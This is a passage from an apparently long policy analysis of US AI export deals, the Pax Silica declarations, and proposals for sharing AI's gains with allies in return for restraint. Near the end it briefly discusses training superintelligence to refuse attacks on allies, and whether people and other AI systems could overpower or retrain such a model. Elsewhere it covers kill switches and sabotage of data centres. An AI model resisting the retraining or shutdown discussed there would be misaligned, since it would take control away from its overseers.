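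| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | To expand access to AI and favour growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | To treat certain technologies and infrastructure as a shared security concern |

The first seven signatories of the Pax Silica declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the Emirates followed in January. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France initially opposed joining, which Brookings cites as an example of Europe's fragmentation. Europe's main asset in any negotiation over chips is the Dutch firm ASML, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens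 the EU's bargaining position.

Pax Silica's signatories take on few duties. When reporters asked Helberg in December 2025 what those duties were, he mentioned sharing information but gave few details, and an observer quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called the initiative "a largely symbolic gesture". The *Pax Silica Declaration* does contain something close to a promise of access, that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Britain, Japan and South Korea had all signed the declaration six months before the June 2026 directive cut them off from Anthropic's best models. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition rested on this understanding.

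The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are the first seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, as published in Tulsa Today, defines sensitive technology partly by the harm its loss could cause, including "undue economic leverage over the participants". But this refers to leverage held by hostile outsiders, so the definition would not cover a signatory that used its own technology to put pressure on another.

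The ten governments proposed five working groups, on regulation that favours innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. At the signing, officials discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so the first results should appear by about May 2027. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anews. It is unclear whether they did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists only ten signatories, but most of it dates from 17 November.

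Pax Silica has little money so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, alongside private investors. Divided equally among the 25 signatories, that would be $10 million each. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up cargo through Panama. The grant's public listing showed total funding of $0, though Bureaucracy Times notes that this does not prove the money was missing.

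Asked about the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Beijing opposed closed groupings along ideological lines, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). For a partner that trades heavily with China, such as South Korea or Australia, Chinese displeasure could be a bigger drawback of signing than any obligation in the text.

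### What each deal gives, asks and leaves revocable

| Deal | Protection | Economic benefit | Restraint required | How the United States can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati campus | Defence partnership, no promise to fight | Permission to buy chips, American-run data centres | Keep American technology from third countries, align security rules | Refuse further licences, or tell American operators to stop |
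| Saudi agreements | Ally status and a defence agreement short of a treaty | Chip licences and an AI partnership | Security and reporting rules for the chips | Refuse licences, or end ally status after 30 days' notice |
| Qatari order | Promise to respond to an armed attack | None in AI | None in AI | Revoke the order |
| American AI Exports Program | None | Easier purchases and possible credit | No Chinese companies or models in the package | Refuse a licence or a loan |
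| Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration | None | Working groups and a small proposed fund | Cooperate on protecting technology | Stop cooperating, since neither text is binding |

Qatar received the strongest promise of defence, but that promise included no AI. The Emirates have the largest AI project but no such promise. Only the Saudi agreements combined substantial protection and AI in one visit.

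Almost everything in the last column can be done quickly. The exception is chips that have already arrived, because refusing an export licence stops only later shipments. Those chips would keep working for years, though American companies run much of the computing capacity the Emirates are due to host and could shut down their part. A chip in Abu Dhabi is therefore harder to withdraw than a model that customers use over the internet, but easier to withdraw than a factory that makes parts the protector needs.

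### Whether any partner has to forgo frontier training

None of these deals asks a partner to stop training frontier models, and some encourage partners to work on them. The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists "frontier foundation models" among the fields where its signatories want to cooperate. South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration while preparing its own frontier programme, and neither government suggested that the two conflicted. The export programme also includes an exemption for a partner's own model.

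G42's licence covers about eight times as many chips as the Swiss used for Apertus, and the chips are newer. That should be ample for a strong national model, though Leicht's plan for matching the American leaders needs more than eighty times as many. The supply of chips and the identity of the operators keep the Emirates from the frontier. This fits Chatham House's description of a country that gave up hopes of full technological independence, which is different from signing a promise to forgo it.

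Washington requires its partners to guard against leaks to China and, in the export packages, to leave out Chinese models. The exclusion of Chinese models matters because an ally cut off from American AI would probably fall back on open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. A ministry that builds its systems around an all-American package may find switching to them slower and more expensive, which would raise the expected cost of hold-up, *h*. But this condition applies only to the package, so the ministry could still run a Chinese or European model elsewhere.

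MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026) summarises the June statement on AI opportunity as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

These deals therefore tell us little about how much an ally would want for forgoing frontier AI. In the earlier condition,

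*g* + *b* − *h* ≥ *s* + *y* + *n*,

the right-hand side is close to zero for a partner that gives up neither models nor income. Any package with a positive net value will do, and the Gulf states were willing to add huge investment promises of their own to get it. The direction of payment is informative all the same. Governments that could have spent that money on weapons chose to spend part of it on access to AI, so a protector that asked them to give up that access would be asking for something they have shown they value highly.

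### Influence well used

Supporters of these deals think that someone will supply the world with AI and that it should be the United States. An ally whose hospitals run on American chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington and less reason to buy from Huawei. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes a senior official who ties America's AI leadership to its ability to export to allies.

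Washington gains influence only from sales that would not have happened otherwise. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against a programme that approves deals the industry would pursue anyway. GPPi has the same doubt, because American companies seem to sell well enough abroad without help, and officials could claim ordinary sales as diplomatic victories. The Gulf chip sales meet this condition better than the export packages do, because they could not have happened without a licence.

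The case for influence also assumes that the partner might otherwise adopt Chinese AI. That is most plausible in countries where Chinese companies already sell widely. It is less plausible for Britain or Japan, which were unlikely to rely heavily on Chinese AI in government anyway.

### Lasting dependence

For buyers, these deals also carry a risk of dependence. Brookings warns that this dependence can extend to defence, science and health services, where a country can keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control. The Atlantic Council reports that partners fear Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement. It concludes that packages made only in America are a poor way to work with Europeans, and recommends combining American and allied technology.

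GPPi describes two ways a dependent buyer might lose out. Washington could make access to restricted chips conditional on buying American products in every layer, or it could offer concessions on an unrelated subject to a government that drops its domestic supplier. A similar link to a dispute over food standards held up Britain's technology deal. GPPi advises European governments to decide in which layers they want to be strong, accept dependence in others, and help competitive European companies into the consortia.

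The contract will largely determine how serious the dependence becomes. A buyer that orders only chips through the new route and runs an open-weight model on them in its own building is exposed mainly when it needs replacements, while a buyer of all five layers is exposed every day.

### A leak of technology

Some American critics worry instead that Washington gives away too much. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, without anyone smuggling them. The November rule addresses this case, so the Commerce Department evidently takes it seriously. Hindustan Times reports criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for failing to close loopholes that could let Chinese firms obtain advanced Nvidia chips. The National, published in the Emirates, also notes warnings that unchecked sharing could erase America's lead in AI.

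A partner is unlikely to be fully dependent on Washington for its AI chips and also able to give China secret access to them. If American operators and inspectors watch a data centre closely enough to shut it down on command, its owner cannot easily rent it to a Chinese laboratory in secret. Both risks can still exist where the United States controls future supplies but cannot see how a partner uses the chips it already has. This is usual when a licence relies on the buyer's own reports, and it gives Washington a motive to put American companies in charge, as it did in Abu Dhabi.

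A protector worried about leaks might eventually ask its partner not to train frontier models, a restraint that these deals leave out. A partner with several gigawatts of chips could train one if it found the researchers and took over the machines, and a government that had licensed those chips would want a say in whether it did. By then the partner would have the data centres, so the United States would have to offer more for the promise than it would have before the chips were delivered.

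## Proposed packages that add a share of AI's gains to protection

Several writers have proposed agreements that go further than the deals Washington has signed since 2025 by restraining AI development, guaranteeing allies a share of its gains, or both. An ally could accept most of these agreements and keep its existing military guarantee. The hard part is ensuring that the protector keeps sharing the gains once it has pulled ahead.

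### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Benefit sharing gives other states some of AI's gains without much changing the balance of power, while power sharing gives them technology or decision rights that do change it. Washington would be sharing benefits if it subsidised the use of American models in Polish hospitals. It would be sharing power if it gave Poland a copy of a frontier model to run on its own machines, or a vote on whether a laboratory could release its next system. The line between the two is blurry, since an irrevocable payment of several per cent of GDP a year would also make Poland more powerful.

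An ally that only has to keep American chips away from third countries will probably accept benefits without power. But a state that has to close its AI programme has reason to insist on power, because it gives up the programme immediately and receives the benefits later, if the protector still chooses to provide them.

Suppose the protector offers $10 billion a year, and the ally discounts future money at 5% a year. Payments certain to continue forever would be worth $200 billion today. With a 10% chance each year that the protector stopped paying for good, they would be worth about $67 billion. An ally whose AI programme was worth $100 billion would accept the certain payments and refuse the risky ones. The protector could offer $15 billion a year, but even that would be too little if the risk of default grew as the protector became stronger. Giving the ally something the protector cannot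 take back might work better.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to citizens and their government. They argue that a government can later withhold the wealth it hands out, so they suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power that only that citizen could use or lease out. By the same logic, an ally would want computers on its own soil and under its own control.

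Power sharing has a drawback for the protector, which usually wants few states to hold dangerous technology. Each copy of a frontier model that it gives away works against that aim.

### What a protector could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the options into resources, access and money. The table adds how easily a protector could withdraw each one.

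| What the protector shares | Examples | If the protector changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, skilled people, training methods | It can stop new deliveries, but chips keep working and people remember what they learned |
| Access to finished models | Applications, online connections for other software, models that anyone can download | It can close an online connection within hours, but cannot recall a downloaded model |
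| Money | Cash, shares in AI companies, a global development fund | It can stop future payments and perhaps freeze the shares |

Offering an ally resources for building AI makes little sense if the ally must promise not to build it. If the ally promises only not to train frontier models, the protector can still offer access and money. If the ally also gives up access, the protector can offer only money, and the sums could be enormous. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth wherever people can use it, and the allies together produce as much as the protector. The allies would lose as much as the protector gains, so compensating them fully would take the protector's entire gain. Letting the allies use the models would cost far less, because serving another customer with a finished model is cheap.

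Dennis, Manning and colleagues mostly have low- and middle-income countries in mind, but two of the difficulties they list also apply to rich allies. Benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary trade, because an ally that accepts "access" as compensation would then receive what it could have bought anyway. Powerful states may also use benefit sharing to press weaker states into policies against their own interests. Dennis and colleagues note that this is a drawback for a recipient that wants independence but may appeal to a state that shares for geopolitical reasons.

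### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI within their borders to common safety standards. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, partly to compensate them for the burden of regulation. All members would keep advanced chips, large cloud services and dangerous models away from states outside the club. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

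Recipients would help design the benefits and choose among them. The options include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, and cash. To enforce the rules, O'Keefe would rely on inspections, peer reviews among members, and the intelligence and diplomacy of the strongest states. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

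O'Keefe himself raises the main objection, that a recipient could collect chips and model weights, then leave the club and keep them. He replies that benefits must strengthen the recipient and still be safe if it defects, but he leaves open how to design them. Online access to models would meet the safety requirement because the club could switch it off. However, the club's strongest member could also switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

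O'Keefe's proposed club would partly address this problem through procedures that check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. If the United States had belonged to such a club in June 2026 and followed its rules, it would have consulted its allies before cutting them off from Anthropic's models. Allies would not have to give up frontier AI to join, since any member that met the safety standards could still train the most capable models.

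### The Secure Chips Agreement and a joint project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes turning American export controls into a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries applied them. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could reform and apply again.

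The agreement could start with a registry of numbered chips and move on to random audits. Later chips might contain features that reveal their location or limit how their owners use them. Belfield thinks the threat of exclusion would be strong because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

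The agreement would give most treaty allies little, because they can already buy these chips with fewer obstacles than the Gulf states face. An ally would be accepting inspections to keep the access it already has, which is more like giving in to a threat than receiving compensation. Saudi Arabia or the Emirates might gain more, since a published standard would replace case-by-case decisions in Washington.

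Belfield expects critics to object that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide states into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not, and antagonise China. He replies that existing controls already encourage smuggling and that diversion was small, though reports of large-scale smuggling to China have since weakened this reply. His answer on China is better, because current controls shut the country out and his agreement would give it a way back in. He concedes that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could resent a limit on their access.

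Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it worked and eventually merge other frontier projects into the joint one. Of the designs in this section, this comes closest to full power sharing. An ally would give up a separate frontier project for a part in the joint one, where the United States would be a partner instead of a competitor.

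One objection is that American companies already lead in AI, so Washington would be giving away part of that lead. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. That might persuade a government worried about those dangers, but probably not one that sees AI mainly as a race.

### Superintelligence Strategy

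Hendrycks, a researcher on AI risks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Its nonproliferation plan aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and it does not ask allies to stop building models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and record every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners claimed, and the chips could shut down if moved to an unauthorised country.

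AI companies would also protect their model weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. The plan does not cover theft by the strongest states, because preventing it would take years and drive foreign researchers away. Public models would refuse dangerous requests, and companies would check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who needed access to sensitive abilities.

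An ally would give up little under this plan and gain some security against attackers whom a defence guarantee does not deter, but it would get no income. Sharing AI's gains between states comes up only in the conclusion, which describes a scenario where several states supervise a slow approach to superintelligence with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

Another part of the strategy, deterrence, may matter more to allies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state seeking dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. If so, the protector could never get far enough ahead to break its promises safely. But an American ally's independence from Washington would then depend partly on Beijing's ability to attack American data centres.

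### A halt that binds the protector too

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China, like everyone else, would stop advancing towards superintelligence. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training Apertus took nearly seven times the 10²⁴ limit, so Switzerland could keep using the model but could not lawfully train another that large.

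The draft changes how much an ally loses relative to other countries. Suppose frontier AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 5%. If an ally gives it up alone, the economies of its protector and any hostile neighbour with frontier AI grow about 34% relative to its own in ten years. If all three give it up, their relative sizes stay the same. A general halt therefore removes the growing military gap and much of the commitment problem, but either way the ally ends the decade about 25% poorer than it would have been with AI.

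Allies would have little say over the rules. The United States and China would form the Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The two could add members or invite others to their discussions but would not have to. An ally could therefore give up frontier training for decades without a vote on when the ban ended.

Hendrycks and his co-authors object that armed forces want the same abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. Scher's team built their draft around verification. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors would locate the chips, gather them in monitored facilities and check their use. Interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections would help expose forbidden research. These measures address cheating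 better than motive, since two governments that both wanted the weapons would not sign.

The draft gives allies some bargaining power because the United States and China would need other countries to pause AI development too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

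### Data centres in return for access parity

Leicht's proposal is for allies and requires no restraint. The ally lets an American laboratory build a large data centre quickly. In return, the laboratory promises access parity, meaning that it will sell in the ally's market any model it sells in the United States. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, and that a country able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for such a deal.

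Laboratories need more computing power to serve their customers, and building abroad would spare them some of the local opposition they meet in the United States and reduce their exposure to a single government. Leicht thinks large American cloud companies might well pay for the buildings. He sees the beginnings of such a deal in OpenAI's plan for a data centre in Norway, which has since become a Microsoft project.

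Commercial parity would not cover restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing or the models the American government uses. For access to those, Leicht expects that an ally's companies and agencies would have to meet shared security standards. Washington would probably set these standards, which would also cover ties to China.

The laboratory has no power over the American government, so the guarantee depends on the laboratory's willingness to lobby. Leicht estimates that a gigawatt of chips and secure buildings for a joint allied project would cost roughly $50 billion. A company that risked losing the use of that much equipment would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption. The ally could seize the building in a dispute, but that would not give it the right to use the model.

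The main objection is that Washington could forbid the access anyway, as it did in June 2026. Leicht replies that the government is unlikely to deny an ally a model that any American company can buy, because it has already accepted the risk of selling that model without strict checks. This is plausible for a general release, but it does not apply to a model that the government reserves for a list of American organisations, as it did with Mythos on 26 June.

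Data centres may also bring limited influence. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether any country can become an "AI oil state" and writes that most middle powers are in a much worse position than the Emirates. An oil exporter owns what it sells, while the host of a data centre supplies land and power for someone else's chips and models. Leicht's access deals need much less influence, because a small incentive may be enough to win an exemption for a trusted ally.

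Chatham House recommends a broader version, in which a country offers AI companies a specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. This would suit a country with expensive electricity but good factories or medical data. The country would have to act early, since Leicht warns that governments that assume they will get AI somewhere may end up scrambling for access on coercive terms.

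A protector could make any of these deals conditional on the ally promising not to train frontier models. An ally with reliable access parity would lose little by agreeing, so offering that access may be the smallest concession that would secure the promise.

### Shares, kill switches and models that refuse

Forethought's plan for the allies combines data-centre deals with other safeguards, such as buying stakes in the leading AI companies. Once these companies list on the stock market, allied governments could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in return for guaranteed access.

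If an ally buys shares, only a discount on the market price would count towards the economic benefit *b*. Shares bought at full price are still useful insurance, because they pay most if AI turns out to be very valuable, which is when an ally loses most by forgoing it. If an ally with a GDP of $1 trillion invests $30 billion and the shares rise tenfold, it gains $270 billion, or 27% of a year's GDP. If AI disappoints, the ally loses some of its investment but has given up little growth. The objection is that shareholders cannot overrule the Commerce Department, and that a hostile administration could freeze the shares too.

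Kill switches would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to frontier AI. The scheme, which Forethought credits to the AI Futures Project, is meant to hold the United States to its promise when it no longer needs them. A variation would put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly list a joint off-switch among the measures that could make deterrence between AI powers more stable.

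An invented example shows the attraction and the danger of a kill switch. Suppose the United States would gain $100 billion by cutting off an ally and has data centres worth $5 trillion to it. It would keep its promise if it saw more than a 2% chance that the ally would use the switch. But if 30 allies each had a switch, and each switch had a 0.1% chance a year of going off through error or hacking, the chance of losing the data centres by accident would be about 3% a year, an expected loss of $150 billion a year. A single switch that the allies could use only together would cut that to $5 billion if it were no more prone to accidents, but it would be slower to use and less likely to protect one small country.

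Washington would probably refuse either arrangement. An ally that destroyed American data centres would also lose the military guarantee, and perhaps start a war.

Forethought's last safeguard is for the United States to train superintelligence to refuse to attack allies or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could also train the models to ensure that allies keep equal access to frontier AI. Forethought's optimistic case is that the United States would give up little by doing this, because it has no wish to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation.

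In the pessimistic case, the promise binds only if the United States can never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. The United States would have to permanently hand over military and political power to a machine. An ally's inspectors could not confirm this by examining the training run. They would need to know whether any group of people and other AI systems could overpower the model, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. The pessimistic case seems stronger, because a refusal that the United States could train away would protect an ally only as long as Washington wanted it to.

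The United States could also agree to smaller steps now, such as publishing the rules of behaviour for the AI its government uses, or training military models to obey international law. Forethought wants allies to press for these steps while they still have leverage.

The allies' leverage under the plan comes largely from the threat that, if Washington denied them access, they would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this step is far from anything politicians would consider today. An ally that relies on American military protection could lose more by making the threat than it would gain from access.

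### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

Stafford and Trager (2022) use a formal model in *The IAEA Solution* to examine when such a bargain can last without an outside enforcer. A leader and a laggard compete over a technology that mainly benefits the state that deploys it but endangers everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue this technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

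The pact can enforce itself if both sides would lose more than they gain by breaking it. The laggard starts racing again if the leader stops sharing its discoveries, and gets no more of them if it races.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. An invented example, much cruder than their model, illustrates one possible reason for each limit. In it, the winner of the race gains $1 trillion, and the leader's discoveries are worth $20 billion to the laggard for each month the leader is ahead.

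| Gap | Laggard's chance of overtaking | What racing is worth to the laggard | Most that the leader can share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | $400 billion | $60 billion | The laggard races |
| 12 months | 10% | $100 billion | $240 billion | A pact is possible |
| 60 months | 0% | Nothing | $1,200 billion | The leader has no reason to share |

At 12 months, the leader would willingly share discoveries worth $100 billion or slightly more, because the pact removes the risk of losing the prize and the danger of the race. At 60 months, it faces no threat, so it keeps its discoveries.

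Most American allies acting alone are in the last row. A joint allied project might move them into the middle row, which is another reason to bargain together. But if the protector keeps pulling ahead, a pact that worked at signing could fail later, because the protector would no longer need its allies' restraint.

Sharing can also backfire. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that sacrifice safety to deploy a dangerous military technology faster. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. If a leader shares enough knowledge to bring a distant laggard within reach of winning such a race, both might skip safety tests that neither would have skipped before.

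Knowledge shared for one purpose may also serve another. For example, a better method for running medical models could help train a frontier model. Open release is the riskiest way to share. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if allies released open models four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have only four months to prepare before every terrorist group had the same abilities.

### The designs compared

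The table scores each design as if governments had adopted it, although several are unlikely to be adopted. The scores are judgements and cover only what each design adds to an existing guarantee.

| Design | Income for the ally | Security for the ally | Credibility after the leader pulls ahead | Restraint obtained from allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Medium, through subsidised access, computing or cash | Medium, through common safety rules | Low, because the strongest members control supply | Medium, since members may train under safety rules |
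| Secure Chips Agreement | Low for allies that can already buy chips | Medium, through inspections everywhere | Low, because suppliers can stop selling | Medium, through certified regulation |
| US-led joint project | High, through a part in the leading project | Medium, through shared control | Medium, if some of the computers are in allied countries | High, since other projects join it |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Low | Medium, mainly against terrorists | Medium, if threats of sabotage hold the leader back | Low, mostly chip tracking |
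| MIRI draft agreement | Low, since only existing AI and narrow uses remain | High, if the halt holds | High, since nobody pulls ahead during the halt | High, through a ban on large training runs |
| Data centres for access parity | High, if access lasts | Low | Low to medium, depending on lobbying | None, unless the protector adds it |
| Shares in AI companies | Medium, and highest if AI booms | None | Low to medium, since governments can freeze shares | None |
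| Kill switches | Indirect, by protecting access | Low, given the danger of accidents and war | High, if the switches still work | None |
| Models that respect sovereignty | Low, unless they also guarantee access | High, if nobody can retrain them | High in theory, but nearly impossible to verify | None |
| Knowledge-sharing pact | Medium, through other discoveries | Medium, through a smaller risk of a race | Low, because a large gap ends the leader's interest | High, for the technology concerned |

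Data centres for access parity and a limit on training would complement each other. The ally would keep nearly all the income from using AI, and could keep a national model like Apertus if the limit were high enough. The guarantee and any extra benefits would then have to compensate only for losing the option to build a frontier model and the risk of being cut off.

That risk comes from the American government, so a contract with a laboratory cannot remove it. Congress could reduce it by changing export law to require a year's notice before the government cuts off a treaty ally, the same notice members must give to leave the defence treaties. A future Congress could repeal the rule, and a president might find a way around it in an emergency, but a year would give a health ministry time to move its hospitals to another model.
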